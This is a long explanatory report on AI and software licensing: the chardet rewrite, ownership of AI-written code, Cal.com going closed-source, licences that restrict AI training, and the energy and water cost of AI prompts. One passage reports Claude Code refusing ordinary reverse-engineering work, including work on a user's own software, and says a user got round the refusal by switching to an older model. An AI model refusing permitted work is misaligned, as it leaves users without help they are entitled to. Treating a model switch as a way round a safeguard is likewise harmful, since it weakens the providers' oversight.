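These tests are good evidence against word-for-word copying but much less useful for detecting a copied design. Corbet gives the example of a model that translates chardet into Lisp, a very different language. The similarity score would be low, but most people would agree that the Lisp version came from the original. Chardet's own history is a real example, since Pilgrim's Python code must have looked quite different from Mozilla's C++, yet it kept Mozilla's licence. A developer could also have a model rewrite a program function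 by function in another style and get a low score.

### Whether version 7.0.0 is a derivative work

The LGPL applies to version 7.0.0 only if that version is a derivative work, meaning it is based on an earlier work and includes some of that work's protected expression. American courts often use a three-step test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) to decide this for software. They describe the original program at several levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines of code. They then set aside everything copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, facts, standard techniques and whatever the task dictates. Finally, they compare what is left with the new program.

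For chardet, the idea of recognising a language by its common pairs of bytes is excluded at the second step. So is counting zero bytes, because every second byte of English text in UTF-16 is zero, and any programmer might use that as a clue. The table of equivalent encodings is mostly a list of facts. Copyright could still protect the choice and arrangement of the program's larger parts.

Version 7.0.0 is arranged very differently from the old program, which ran dozens of detectors side by side, scored each one, and chose the one with the highest confidence. The new version goes through twelve stages in order, and each stage either identifies the encoding or passes on a shorter list of candidates. Blanchard adds that encoding detectors written separately for Firefox and by Google use much the same basic techniques. The comparison is his own, but anyone can check it because the code of all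 these programs is public.

Pilgrim argues that people with "ample exposure to the originally licensed code" can't escape the LGPL by calling their work a complete rewrite. He is right that this was not a clean-room rewrite and that modified versions must stay under the LGPL. But copyright doesn't stop people from using what they learned from a program to write a different one. Exposure is a good reason to look closely for copied expression, but Pilgrim did not identify any in his objection.

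Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, made the same point in a comment on the project's GitHub page, reproduced by Willison. He saw no current basis for requiring the LGPL, because nobody had shown that the new version contained protected material from the old ones. He added that he would probably not have chosen the MIT licence himself. Meeker, an open-source lawyer, thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright and that much of the anger had more to do with the community's expectations.

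Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, took a more practical view in a comment that Blanchard quotes. He advised against rejecting an AI-written open-source program over legal risk if tests had confirmed its low similarity to other works. This is advice about risk, and a court could still disagree. Perens also compared AI to a blender whose output nobody can trace to any one source. The comparison fits chardet 7.0.0 fairly well, but it is too generous as a general rule because models sometimes reproduce long passages.

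On the published evidence, Blanchard has the better legal argument. No court has yet ruled on a rewrite by a model trained on the original code; *Doe v. GitHub* concerned missing copyright notices. An independent study that found protected structure in the new code would weaken Blanchard's argument.

### The name and its users

A rewrite can be legally independent and still be unfair to the program's earlier authors. Blanchard released the new code as the next version of chardet, so it reached many people through a routine update. Corbet thinks a new module called, say, "detectchar" would have drawn far less criticism. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that the value lies in the name, which thousands of projects already list as a dependency, and that independent code should have its own identity.

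Blanchard considered a new name but decided against it because many projects would never have switched, and their users would have missed the improvements in speed and accuracy. He also suggests that faster code could save a measurable amount of energy at this scale, though he gives no figures. These are decent reasons for keeping the name, but they don't justify changing the licence at the same time, because users would have had the same gains if the faster code had stayed under the LGPL.

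The release notes called version 7.0.0 a drop-in replacement, but it changed some of the encoding names that the library returns. The project had to restore the old names in version 7.1.0.

Many users stayed on the old version, 5.2.0. According to pepy.tech's *chardet* (2026), it accounted for 36.9% of downloads over three months, compared with 39.5% for version 7.4.3. Automated build machines make many of these downloads, so the figures don't measure the number of users, but both versions were clearly in wide use.

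The people who wrote the old code lost the most. They had contributed on the understanding that anyone who distributed an improved chardet would share the improvements. A company can now put the new version in a closed product and keep its changes private. Users gain that freedom too, but if a court ever sided with Pilgrim, some of them would be distributing LGPL code under the wrong license terms.

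Blanchard also has a claim to the name. Meeker treats this as a trademark question and suggests that Blanchard may effectively control the name after so many years of work. Willison recalls a comment that it would be absurd to bar someone from writing a new encoding detector because they had volunteered to maintain an old one. That is a strong argument for letting Blanchard write the program but a weaker one for letting him use the same name, since under a different name both he and the earlier authors would have kept what they had built.

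### Whether anyone owns AI-written code

Even if version 7.0.0 is not derived from Pilgrim's code, Blanchard may not own the copyright in it. If nobody owns the copyright, nobody can attach licence conditions to the code's use. The US Copyright Office has taken the view since 1965 that a human must create the expression in a work, with the computer as an aid. According to FSFE, the Office reaffirmed this for AI in a January 2025 report.

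In the Copyright Office's view, prompts alone do not make the user the author of the output. The user supplies ideas, but the model determines how they are expressed, and the same prompt can produce different results each time. Repeatedly revising a prompt doesn't help, because copyright protects original expression, not effort. FSFE compares this to a case in which a charity gave a sculptor detailed instructions for a statue, and the US Supreme Court treated the sculptor as the author.

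A person can still own part of a work made with AI. The Copyright Office refused protection for the Midjourney images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but accepted it for the human-written text and the author's selection and arrangement of text and images. FSFE thinks the same reasoning could cover a developer who designs a program's structure and fits generated functions into it. The developer would own the program as a whole, but not the individual generated functions. Code that a person writes and a model then corrects can also keep its protection, as long as the person's expression remains recognisable.

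Blanchard set the requirements, worked on the design and reviewed the results, but says he did not write the code by hand. He stresses that Claude made the implementation choices, to show that the new code is independent of his memory of the old. But to hold copyright in the code, he would have to claim those choices as his own.

On 24 March he changed the licence again, to 0BSD, which doesn't require credit, and applied it to all earlier 7.x releases. This sensibly avoids the question of whether anyone owns the code, because users may do almost anything with it either way. But it doesn't answer Pilgrim's objection, because a program can be too mechanical in origin to earn a new copyright and still contain someone else's protected expression. As the FSFE points out, a developer who distributes such code is generally liable even without knowing that the model copied it.

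The ownership problem is far more serious for copyleft projects than for permissively licensed ones. If a model generated most of a GPL program, its maintainers might have no right to require anyone to share improvements to the generated parts. A permissively licensed project would lose little more than the right to be credited.

Copyright law on AI output varies outside the United States. British law treats the person who makes the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, and Irish law has a similar rule. However, FSFE says that British courts have not yet applied the British rule to the output of language models. A Munich court refused copyright in three AI-generated logos, but accepted that a user's successive prompts might produce a result that reflects the user's personality.

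Some commentators doubt that courts will leave so much software without a copyright owner. In *AI has no copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026) points out that the cases people usually cite are all American, and that Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code. The programmer Armin Ronacher thinks a court could put all AI-generated code in the public domain for lack of human input, but he does not think this is very likely.

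In the meantime, the FSFE advises developers to design a program's structure themselves and keep a record of what they wrote, arranged or changed. Chardet's changelog already provides part of such a record by marking the entries that Blanchard made "via Claude".

### AI-written replacements for Adobe's applications

In October 2026 Brandon Thomas, who runs the company ArtCraft, announced open-source replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) reports that Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to write them and released them under the permissive MIT and Apache licences. The replacements reproduce only some of Adobe's features so far, and Thomas calls them "super early alpha". He also said he would replace Microsoft Office and the design program AutoCAD, and ArtCraft now offers WordCraft, GridCraft, DeckCraft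 and CADCraft, all still under development.

Copyright doesn't give Adobe control over the idea of a photo editor, or Pilgrim control over the idea of an encoding detector. Thomas may have a better defence than Blanchard, because Adobe keeps its source code secret and Claude is unlikely to have learned much of it. But Adobe could still object to copied icons or screen designs, or rely on patents, which can cover a method no matter who wrote the code. It also has the money to sue, whereas a lawsuit would be expensive and risky for Pilgrim.

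All these programs are still unfinished, so Walled Culture goes too far when it concludes that such projects effectively make copyright protection for commercial software moot. Writing the first version is also only part of the cost. Meeker argues that a company that rewrites a library just to avoid copyleft usually ends up with a separate version that it must maintain alone and that few others trust, which costs more than following the licence. That expense did not deter Blanchard, because he was already maintaining chardet and kept its users.

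If rewriting becomes cheap enough to threaten both kinds of software, companies may cope better than open-source projects. Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software* notes that a company can still sell support and take legal responsibility for its product, while a volunteer who chose copyleft so that others would share their changes has no similar alternative.

AI companies may also restrict this kind of work. At the end of October, users reported that Claude Code had begun refusing reverse-engineering tasks with Opus 5.5, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted by Walled Culture. One of them was checking software he was developing himself. He got round the refusal by switching to an older model, which a determined copier could also do.

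### Where the dispute stands

In March, Corbet expected the licence change to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, and so far it has. The project released chardet 7.7.0 on 18 October 2026 under the same name and the 0BSD licence, and states on its page that versions 7 and later do not derive from the original code. Other projects have reacted by tightening their own terms. Asahi Linux, for example, announced in November that it was moving from the MIT licence to the GPL, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026).

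Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, is leading an analysis of the chardet case. He has promised to publish the results but expects the work to take a long time. Until then, he advises anyone who uses chardet commercially to call their lawyer. A developer who wants to avoid the question can stay on version 6.0.0, whose LGPL terms nobody disputes, but will miss later fixes. Another option is to switch to charset-normalizer, an MIT-licensed encoding detector.

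## Cal.com and the move to tighter licence terms

On 14 April 2026 Cal.com, which runs a service for booking meetings, announced that it would stop publishing the source code of its main product after five years of doing so. *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (Pumfleet, 2026) gives security as the only reason. Bailey Pumfleet, the chief executive, wrote that AI can now search published code systematically for vulnerabilities, so open source is increasingly like "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault".

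Chardet's new licence gave its users more freedom, whereas most of Cal.com's customers can no longer read the source code of the software that holds their bookings. Other developers want to keep their code public but add terms about AI training, and some companies that release models restrict how people may use them.

### What Cal.com closed and what it left open

Most of the old code was under the copyleft AGPL, while features for large customers were under a separate commercial licence. Cal.com's changelog for version 6.4 calls the old commercial edition "source-available". Companies that run this edition on their own servers still have access to the private code.

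The company released the remaining open code as Cal.diy, under the MIT licence. Williams, in *Moving to closed-source*, lists the features the company removed, including teams, automated reminders, single sign-on and analytics. The core scheduling and booking code remains. Former Cal.com interns maintain Cal.diy, and the *Cal.diy* project page recommends it strictly for "personal, non-production use".

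A club or small business that ran the old open version on its own server now has no good option. It can become a paying customer, use software whose own page carries a warning against using it, or keep the last AGPL version and fix any security problems itself.

### Whether hiding the code makes it safer

Hiding code makes flaws harder to find for attackers and for outside reviewers, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a program has N flaws that an attacker could use. Let d be the chance that defenders find and fix a given flaw first, and a the chance that attackers find it if the defenders don't. On average, the number of flaws open to attack is

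N × (1 − d) × a

In an invented example, a program has 20 flaws, and d is 0.8 and a is 0.5 while the code is public. Attackers then find 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2 usable flaws. If closing the code cuts a to 0.2 and d falls only to 0.6, attackers find 1.6 flaws and the program is safer. If d falls to 0.4 instead, they find 2.4 and it is less safe. Nobody has published these values for Cal.com, and the company and its critics disagree mostly because they guess different values.

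There is good evidence that AI has raised the security risk for public code. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the security firm Searchlight Cyber gave OpenAI's model the source code of WordPress, which runs many websites. In just over ten hours, and for about $25, the model found an SQL injection flaw and turned it into a way to run any code on the server. Pumfleet's example was a 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel". It's FOSS points out that the system was OpenBSD and its developers have since fixed the flaw.

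Cal.com also quoted the head of a security company, who said open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit" than closed ones. Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* repeats the figure from ZDNet and gives no measurements to support it.

Open projects have a further problem, because they often publish a fix before all their users have installed it. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, so keeping a flaw secret while preparing a fix is less useful. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports his conclusion that projects must patch and release faster. The danger is greatest for people who run the software themselves, whereas a company that hosts its own product can update its servers before publishing the change.

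### How other developers replied

Discourse (2026), a company whose open-source forum software serves more than 22,000 communities, gave the most detailed reply. It argued that attackers don't need the source code, because a web application sends much of its code to the user's browser and an AI can test the running system from outside. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* added that models can analyse compiled programs, and cited a model that found a bug in machine code from 1986.

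The point about compiled programs applies less to Cal.com, because the company runs its main program on its own servers and most customers never receive a copy. The browser code reveals some information, but the checks that decide who may read a booking should run on the server, where outsiders can test them but not read their code. Closing the code therefore probably makes an attacker's work harder.

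Cal.com benefits less from closing its code than a product that was never public would. Attackers can keep copies of the old code, and they can still read the scheduling engine in Cal.diy. Pumfleet says the production version has new code for logins and data handling, which reduces the overlap. But Williams describes fixing the same vulnerabilities in both versions while the company maintained them side by side, so a flaw found in Cal.diy may well exist in the private product.

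Discourse had better evidence that AI scanning can help defenders. It fixed 50 security issues in one monthly release after scanning its own code with GPT-5.4 for several days. The model first examines each of several hundred controllers, the parts of the program that handle users' requests. For each suspected flaw, an agent must then write a test that demonstrates the problem on a working copy of Discourse. People see only the flaws confirmed this way, usually with a draft fix.

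A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, but only about $50 on a subsidised $200-a-month plan. Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside scans the year before. Cheap discovery also led the company to pause cash rewards for reported flaws, because it could no longer judge the reports fairly.

Cal.com can run the same scans on private code, so d would not fall to zero. Pumfleet worries that no scan shows when the work is finished. In a discussion in May, transcribed in apenwarr's *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026), he said that different tools give different answers and that Cal.com had no access to Claude Mythos. This Anthropic model has strong hacking abilities and was then open only to selected organisations. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale and blogs as apenwarr, was more hopeful. He said that most software has never had a security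 review and that AI can now check every change.

A defender who scans first removes most of what an attacker would find if both use similar tools, but has to pay for many scans if every tool finds different flaws. Willison (2026) cites Drew Breunig's argument that companies have a strong reason to spend heavily on reviews, because the UK's AI Security Institute got better results from Mythos the more it spent. But according to Sharma (2026), in *Cal.com Went Closed Source and Nobody Bought the Excuse*, Willison thinks this favours open source, because the many users of an open project can share the cost of checking it.

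Discourse also suspected that Cal.com's real reasons were commercial, such as competitors copying the product or investors asking why the company gave it away. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this. A company that mainly feared copying would be unlikely to release its scheduling engine under the MIT licence, as Cal.com did, although Cal.com held back the features that businesses pay for. Pumfleet also says that Cal.com would open its code again if the situation changed. However, when the company first adopted the AGPL, it said that publishing its enterprise code would improve security because researchers could review it. Discourse has a commercial interest too, since openness is part of what it sells.

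### What outside reviewers found in PHP

The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how much outsiders can contribute when they can read the code. PHP, a programming language, runs on the servers of about 70% of websites, by some estimates. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let a stranger run code on almost any of those servers. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an OpenAI-funded audit of the source code. A team at Wiz, a Google-owned security company, independently found both flaws some weeks later.

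OpenAI presented this as proof that AI lets defenders find flaws before attackers do. Calif was more cautious, saying that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model, and it had used only generally available models. That makes the finding less reassuring, because criminals can buy the same models and study the same history. Wiz's discovery also shows that more than one team could find the flaws during the two months before the fix.

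The release went badly. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready and almost succeeded. Many sites went offline while they waited.

PHP could not have followed Cal.com's example, because every website that uses PHP needs a copy of it. PHP is also far more important than a booking service, so OpenAI had a reason to pay for the audit. A small open project can't count on such help, though Cal.com did get some outside attention. *Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in January, while the code was still public, researchers at Gecko Security showed that attackers could take over any account and read private meeting details. Researchers can still test the service from outside, but they now have less code to examine.

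### Proofs that a flaw is absent

A scan can miss flaws, so a clean result does not prove that the code has none. A machine-checked proof can rule out a whole type of flaw. The author states a property precisely, such as "this function never writes outside its memory", and writes a proof that the code has it. A proof checker, a program that applies fixed logical rules, then verifies every step.

This used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error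 on any input up to a set size.

Proofs partly address Pumfleet's complaint that no tool can say whether a program is secure, but a proof covers only the property someone has written down. The flaws Gecko found in Cal.com concerned who could see which data, and a proof about memory would not have revealed them. To rule them out, a developer would have to state the access rules exactly, which is difficult in a product with teams, guests and shared calendars.

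Open code has an advantage here, because anyone with the code and the proof can run the checker. A company could also prove things about its private code, but its customers would have to trust that it had checked the version it runs.

### Other ways to tighten the terms

Closing the code is the strictest option, and the table compares it with other kinds of terms. Mann quotes the company's commercial licence in *Cal.com*, and *Are ChatGPT and Other Similar Systems the Modern Lernaean Hydras of AI?* (2023) proposes the revised MIT licence. Researchers proposed the Contextual Copyleft AI License (CCAI) in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* in 2026, and Antipov (2026) summarises it in *Хватит халявы* ("No more freebies"). The last two rows describe licences already in use for models.

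| Type of terms | Example | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Closed source | Cal.com since April 2026 | The public cannot read the production code |
| Source-available | Cal.com's older commercial licence | Production use requires a paid subscription |
| Ban on AI training | Proposed revision of the MIT licence | No training or inference without the copyright holder's permission |
| Copyleft for models | CCAI | Anyone who trains a model on the code must disclose its architecture and training data |
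| Limit on large companies | Meta's Llama 4 licence | Companies that had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission |
| Limits on use | StarCoder's licence, from the RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses) family | No generating malware, and anyone who passes the model on must keep the limits |

The proposed MIT revision forbids use of the code "for the training or inference of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models". When a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, the model runs inference on the surrounding code, so ordinary users would need the author's permission to work on the program with an agent. An author who objects only to training should leave out the word "inference". *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) suggests a narrower "NT" (no train) label for academic publications.

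CCAI, by contrast, allows training on the licensed code but treats the resulting model as a derivative work, so the model's developer has to be open about it. According to Antipov, CCAI's designers want to prevent "open washing", in which a company publishes a model's weights and calls the model open but keeps the training data secret.

Some authors may already have similar rights under existing licences. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) argues that strong copyleft licences such as the GPL could extend to a model, its training code and any new data, while weaker ones such as the LGPL would cover only the modified parts. The paper also notes that a company may have no right to publish the rest of its training data, in which case it could not comply.

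The limits in model licences mostly protect other interests. Meta's 700-million threshold affects only a few very large companies, probably including its main competitors. The RAIL licences are meant to prevent harm to third parties, but they are unlikely to deter someone who writes malware and are more useful against a company with a reputation to lose.

### Why these terms are not open source

The Open Source Initiative maintains the Open Source Definition, ten criteria that most of the industry uses to decide whether a licence is open source. Under the sixth, a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. A ban on AI training breaks this rule, and so does a ban on malware, however reasonable it is. The Llama threshold also fails the definition because it treats some companies differently.

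The rule has a practical purpose. A Linux distribution combines thousands of packages, and if each came with its own list of forbidden uses, hardly anyone could be sure of obeying them all. Authors also disagree about which uses are harmful. One might forbid use in weapons research and another use by abortion clinics, and companies would have to interpret every clause.

Supporters of training bans can reply that the criteria date from the 1990s, when nobody expected a single use to take in all public code at once and return neither credit nor improvements. That is a fair complaint about the rule's effects. But a project that adds a ban would lose the open-source label, distributions that accept only open-source software would have to drop it, and many companies would stop using it. CCAI is closer to the definition because, like copyleft, it allows every use on condition of disclosure, but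 it is unclear whether it would qualify.

### What a licence cannot forbid

A copyright licence gives permission on conditions, which bind only people who need the permission. A critic may quote a few lines of a novel in a review even if the publisher prints "no quotation in reviews" on the first page, because the law already allows it. Similarly, if a court decides that training on public code is fair use, a company can train on that code without infringing copyright, even if the licence forbids it. American courts have not settled whether such training is fair use.

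According to Antipov, CCAI's designers accept this limit and consider their licence workable only if training is not fair use. The proposed MIT revision doesn't address the limit. It declares that unauthorised use by an AI model breaches copyright law, but that is for courts and legislators to decide. It also claims to override the terms of service of the site that hosts the code, although anyone who uploads code to GitHub has already agreed to GitHub's terms.

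In the European Union, a clear refusal can have more effect, because the exception for commercial data mining allows owners to opt out. The law provides this opt-out, so an author can use it without changing the licence. Even there, an author may struggle to prove a breach, since companies rarely publish a full list of their training data. Copyleft terms are also difficult to enforce when someone uses a model to rewrite the program, as Blanchard did with chardet.

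Hollich gives similar advice in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, written on behalf of Creative Commons, whose licences are the most common for texts and images. Restrictive licences make a work less useful to people while "doing little to prevent AI usage". Creative Commons is instead developing a standard contract for AI companies that want bulk access to large collections, and plans public tests in early 2027. A contract can bind a company that signs it even if copyright law would allow the training. This suits a museum or an archive that controls access to its collection, but a programmer can't bargain over access to a repository that is already public.

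### How common such changes are

There seem to be no reliable figures on how many projects have tightened their terms because of AI. Cal.com and Asahi Linux made news by changing their licences, but projects that keep theirs rarely do unless they announce it, as Discourse did. A researcher could get a better answer by comparing the licence files of a random sample of projects over several years, since Git keeps the old versions.

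Companies were already tightening their licences before AI could find flaws in their code. Elastic, which makes a search engine, and the database company Redis moved to source-available licences in 2021 and 2024, mainly because cloud companies were selling services based on their software. Both later offered the AGPL, an open-source licence, as an option. Any count of companies leaving open source because of AI would therefore have to separate AI from older commercial motives and include projects that changed back.

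Some authors may stop publishing without changing a licence, and a survey of licence files would miss them. In *AI and the Destruction of the Creative Commons*, Wisniewski (2026) writes of having "every incentive to not share my work", because models ignore licences, attackers can scan the code and AI-written contributions take up maintainers' spare time. This is one person's opinion, but withholding code would also harm people outside the dispute, including beginners, who learn from public repositories much as Wisniewski learned by typing in code from magazines.

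## What Google and Mistral published about energy, water and carbon

AI scans like Discourse's also use electricity and water, but the amounts are much harder to find out than the price because most AI companies don't publish them. In July 2025, the French company Mistral published an assessment of its model Mistral Large 2, and in August Google published measurements for its Gemini chatbot. Both companies gave figures for a single request and explained how they had calculated them.

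Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity in May 2025, enough to run a 100-watt television for just under nine seconds. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives figures for a 400-token reply from the company's assistant, Le Chat. Both companies report carbon emissions in grams of CO₂ equivalent, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

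| | Google, median text prompt | Mistral, 400-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Carbon | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Carbon accounting | Market-based | Location-based |
| Water counted | Cooling at the data centre | Supply chain included |
| Making the hardware | In the carbon figure only | Included |
| Training | Left out | Published separately, but mixed with use |

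Mistral's reply appears to emit 38 times as much carbon and use 173 times as much water as Google's prompt. Much of that difference comes from what each company counted, but some of it may be real, since the models and machines differ and Google doesn't give the length of its median prompt.

### What belongs to a prompt

Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt has four parts. The AI chips that run the model use 0.14 Wh, and the ordinary processors and memory in the same machines use 0.06 Wh. Google also keeps spare machines switched on for sudden rises in demand, which adds 0.02 Wh. Cooling and power conversion add the last 0.02 Wh.

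Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a much lower figure, 0.10 Wh, by counting only the energy of the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. This is closer to what researchers measure when they run a model on a busy test machine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt but did not explain what that includes, so the companies' figures cannot show whether ChatGPT uses more energy than Gemini.

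Google and Mistral both left out users' devices, and Google also left out the internet connection. Both included hardware manufacturing, which accounts for most of the 0.010 g that Google adds to the carbon from electricity. Mistral had to approximate this part because there is no reliable inventory of the materials and energy needed to make an AI chip. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out Mistral's assessment, asks chip companies such as Nvidia to release better data.

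### Two ways to count the carbon

The carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity depends heavily on how the electricity is generated. According to *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French communications regulator Arcep, electricity in Poland had 17.6 times the carbon content of electricity in France in 2024. Location-based accounting uses the average carbon content of electricity on the grids where a company's data centres are. Market-based accounting gives the company credit for the clean electricity it has contracted to buy, even if its data centres run on grids with many gas and coal plants.

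For 2024, Google's location-based average was 345 g per kWh and its market-based average was 94 g. Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based one:

0.24 Wh × 94 g/kWh + 0.010 g for hardware ≈ 0.033 g

With the location-based average, the same prompt comes to 0.093 g, nearly three times as much. An outside estimate could easily be higher still. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of models that outsiders can't measure. By default, it assumes that gas generators next to the data centre supply the power and that cooling and other overhead add 45%, compared with about 9% for Google.

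| Assumptions for the same Gemini prompt | Carbon |
|---|---|
| Google's market-based average, 94 g/kWh | 0.03 g |
| Google's location-based average, 345 g/kWh | 0.09 g |
| On-site gas at 640 g/kWh and 45% overhead | 0.21 g |

The case for the market-based method is that long contracts help pay for new wind and solar farms. Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts (GW) of clean energy in 2025, according to its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). Carbone 4 counters that the accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up the move away from fossil fuels. A company can also claim a low figure without changing what the power stations near its data centre burn. The location-based figure is more useful for comparing two models because it reflects their electricity use and location, not the companies' purchasing. Mistral used the location-based method, and Google's paper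 contains the numbers needed to calculate a location-based figure.

### Water at the data centre and the power station

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water. Google's use 1.15 litres for each kWh that the machines consume. At that rate, the prompt's 0.22 Wh, which excludes the overhead, requires about 0.25 mL of water. This matches the published 0.26 mL apart from rounding.

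That figure leaves out the water used to generate the electricity. Gas, coal and nuclear plants need large amounts of water for cooling. Among the largest technology companies, only Meta publishes this indirect use. According to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026), the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao calculated from Meta's 2025 disclosures that its indirect use was about 24 times the water used at its own data centres. If the same ratio applied to Google, the prompt would use about 6.5 mL in total. De Vries-Gao warns that nobody knows whether Meta's ratio is typical.

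Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote an earlier study of AI's water use, objected to the omission. "They're just hiding the critical information," he told The Verge, as quoted in PC Gamer. "Hiding" is too strong, because Google stated that it counted only water for cooling. But Elsworth and colleagues describe their 0.26 mL as orders of magnitude below Mistral's 45 mL. That comparison is misleading because Mistral's method includes water used along the supply chain.

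Peter Gleick, a water researcher, told Axios that it is "probably not totally fair" to hold technology companies responsible for the water a power station uses. He still thought it was legitimate to ask about that water, because doing so would encourage the companies to buy solar and wind power, which need little water. Reporting the water used by data centres and by power stations separately would address both concerns.

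### Why the median says little about an agent

Google's median is unusual. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the Gemini app, ranked the models by this average, and found the model that handled the middle prompt. They reported that model's average as the median.

Suppose 60% of prompts go to a small model that uses 0.2 Wh on average, and 40% go to a large one that uses 5 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh, but the average is 2.12 Wh, and only the average gives the total energy when multiplied by the number of prompts. If the small model's share then fell to 49%, the median would jump to 5 Wh, while the average would rise only to about 2.65 Wh.

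This also matters for Google's best-known claim, that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Most of the fall, a factor of 23, came from changes to the models. The models may well have become more efficient, but a median of this kind can also drop sharply when a company moves the middle prompt to a smaller model, and Google hasn't published the average.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. The median is a reasonable measure of an ordinary chat, but developers' prompts are often among the demanding ones. Reasoning models need much more computation because they write a long series of intermediate steps before answering. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) cites an outside estimate of 33.8 Wh, about 140 times Google's median, for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 tokens of input, 1,500 tokens of output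 and a high reasoning setting.

A coding agent uses more energy per request than a chatbot because one request can lead to dozens of model calls. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates that his own prompts to Claude Code used around 600 times as much energy as a median chat prompt. He compares counting prompts to measuring driving by trips instead of distance.

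Estimates for agents are much less certain than Google's measurement. Yan and colleagues, for example, had no data on energy use per token, so they inferred it from OpenAI's prices. Output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens, so they assumed that output also takes six times the energy. Prices also reflect profit and competition, so they are a rough guide to energy use at best.

### Training once and answering many times

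A company pays the environmental cost of training a model once, however many people use it afterwards. The cost of inference grows with every reply. If training causes T grams of carbon, each reply causes m grams and the model gives N replies in its lifetime, then:

total = T + m × N

average per reply = T / N + m

Mistral reports emissions of 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent for each Mistral Large 2 reply. It also reports 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water under the heading of training. If all of that carbon came from training, it would equal the emissions from about 18 billion replies. Divided among one billion replies, it would add 20.4 g to each reply's 1.14 g. Divided among 100 billion, it would add only 0.2 g to each, but the replies themselves would have emitted 114,000 tonnes.

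It is unclear whether the whole total came from training, because Mistral describes it as the model's impact "after 18 months of usage". *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* attributes all of it to training, whereas The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* attributes it to training and use together. The 18-month period is also odd, because Mistral released the model in July 2024 and the total runs only to January 2025. Willison complained in February 2026 that the report doesn't separate training energy from inference energy. The sums above therefore give an upper limit for training.

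Google left measuring the impact of training for future work. Excluding training is defensible when estimating what one more prompt adds, because the training has already happened, but less so when assessing a whole product, since companies keep training new models and pay for them with income from the old ones.

### What the 2026 disclosures added

Neither Google nor Mistral has published a full update of its per-request figures. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, the page accompanying its 2026 environmental report, repeats the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025. Google adds in a footnote that the estimates may change and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic has published no figures per prompt or per token, according to Hausfather. Arcep found no environmental information for 84% of AI models.

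Alphabet, Google's parent company, used 44 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 44 billion kWh, of energy in 2025, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. The accountants gave only limited assurance, which involves much less checking than a full audit.

| Alphabet's emissions from purchased energy, 2025 | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
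| North America | 11.7 | 0.8 |
| Asia Pacific | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Whole world | 15.1 | 2.8 |

Worldwide, the location-based total was 5.4 times the market-based one, compared with a ratio of 3.7 between the two averages for 2024. The choice of method therefore matters more than it did when Google published its paper. The company's contracts for clean electricity cover most of its use in North America but little of its use in Asia. Alphabet still reports that it got 100% of its electricity from renewable sources, because that percentage compares worldwide totals for the year, so a surplus of wind power in one region can make up for coal power in another.

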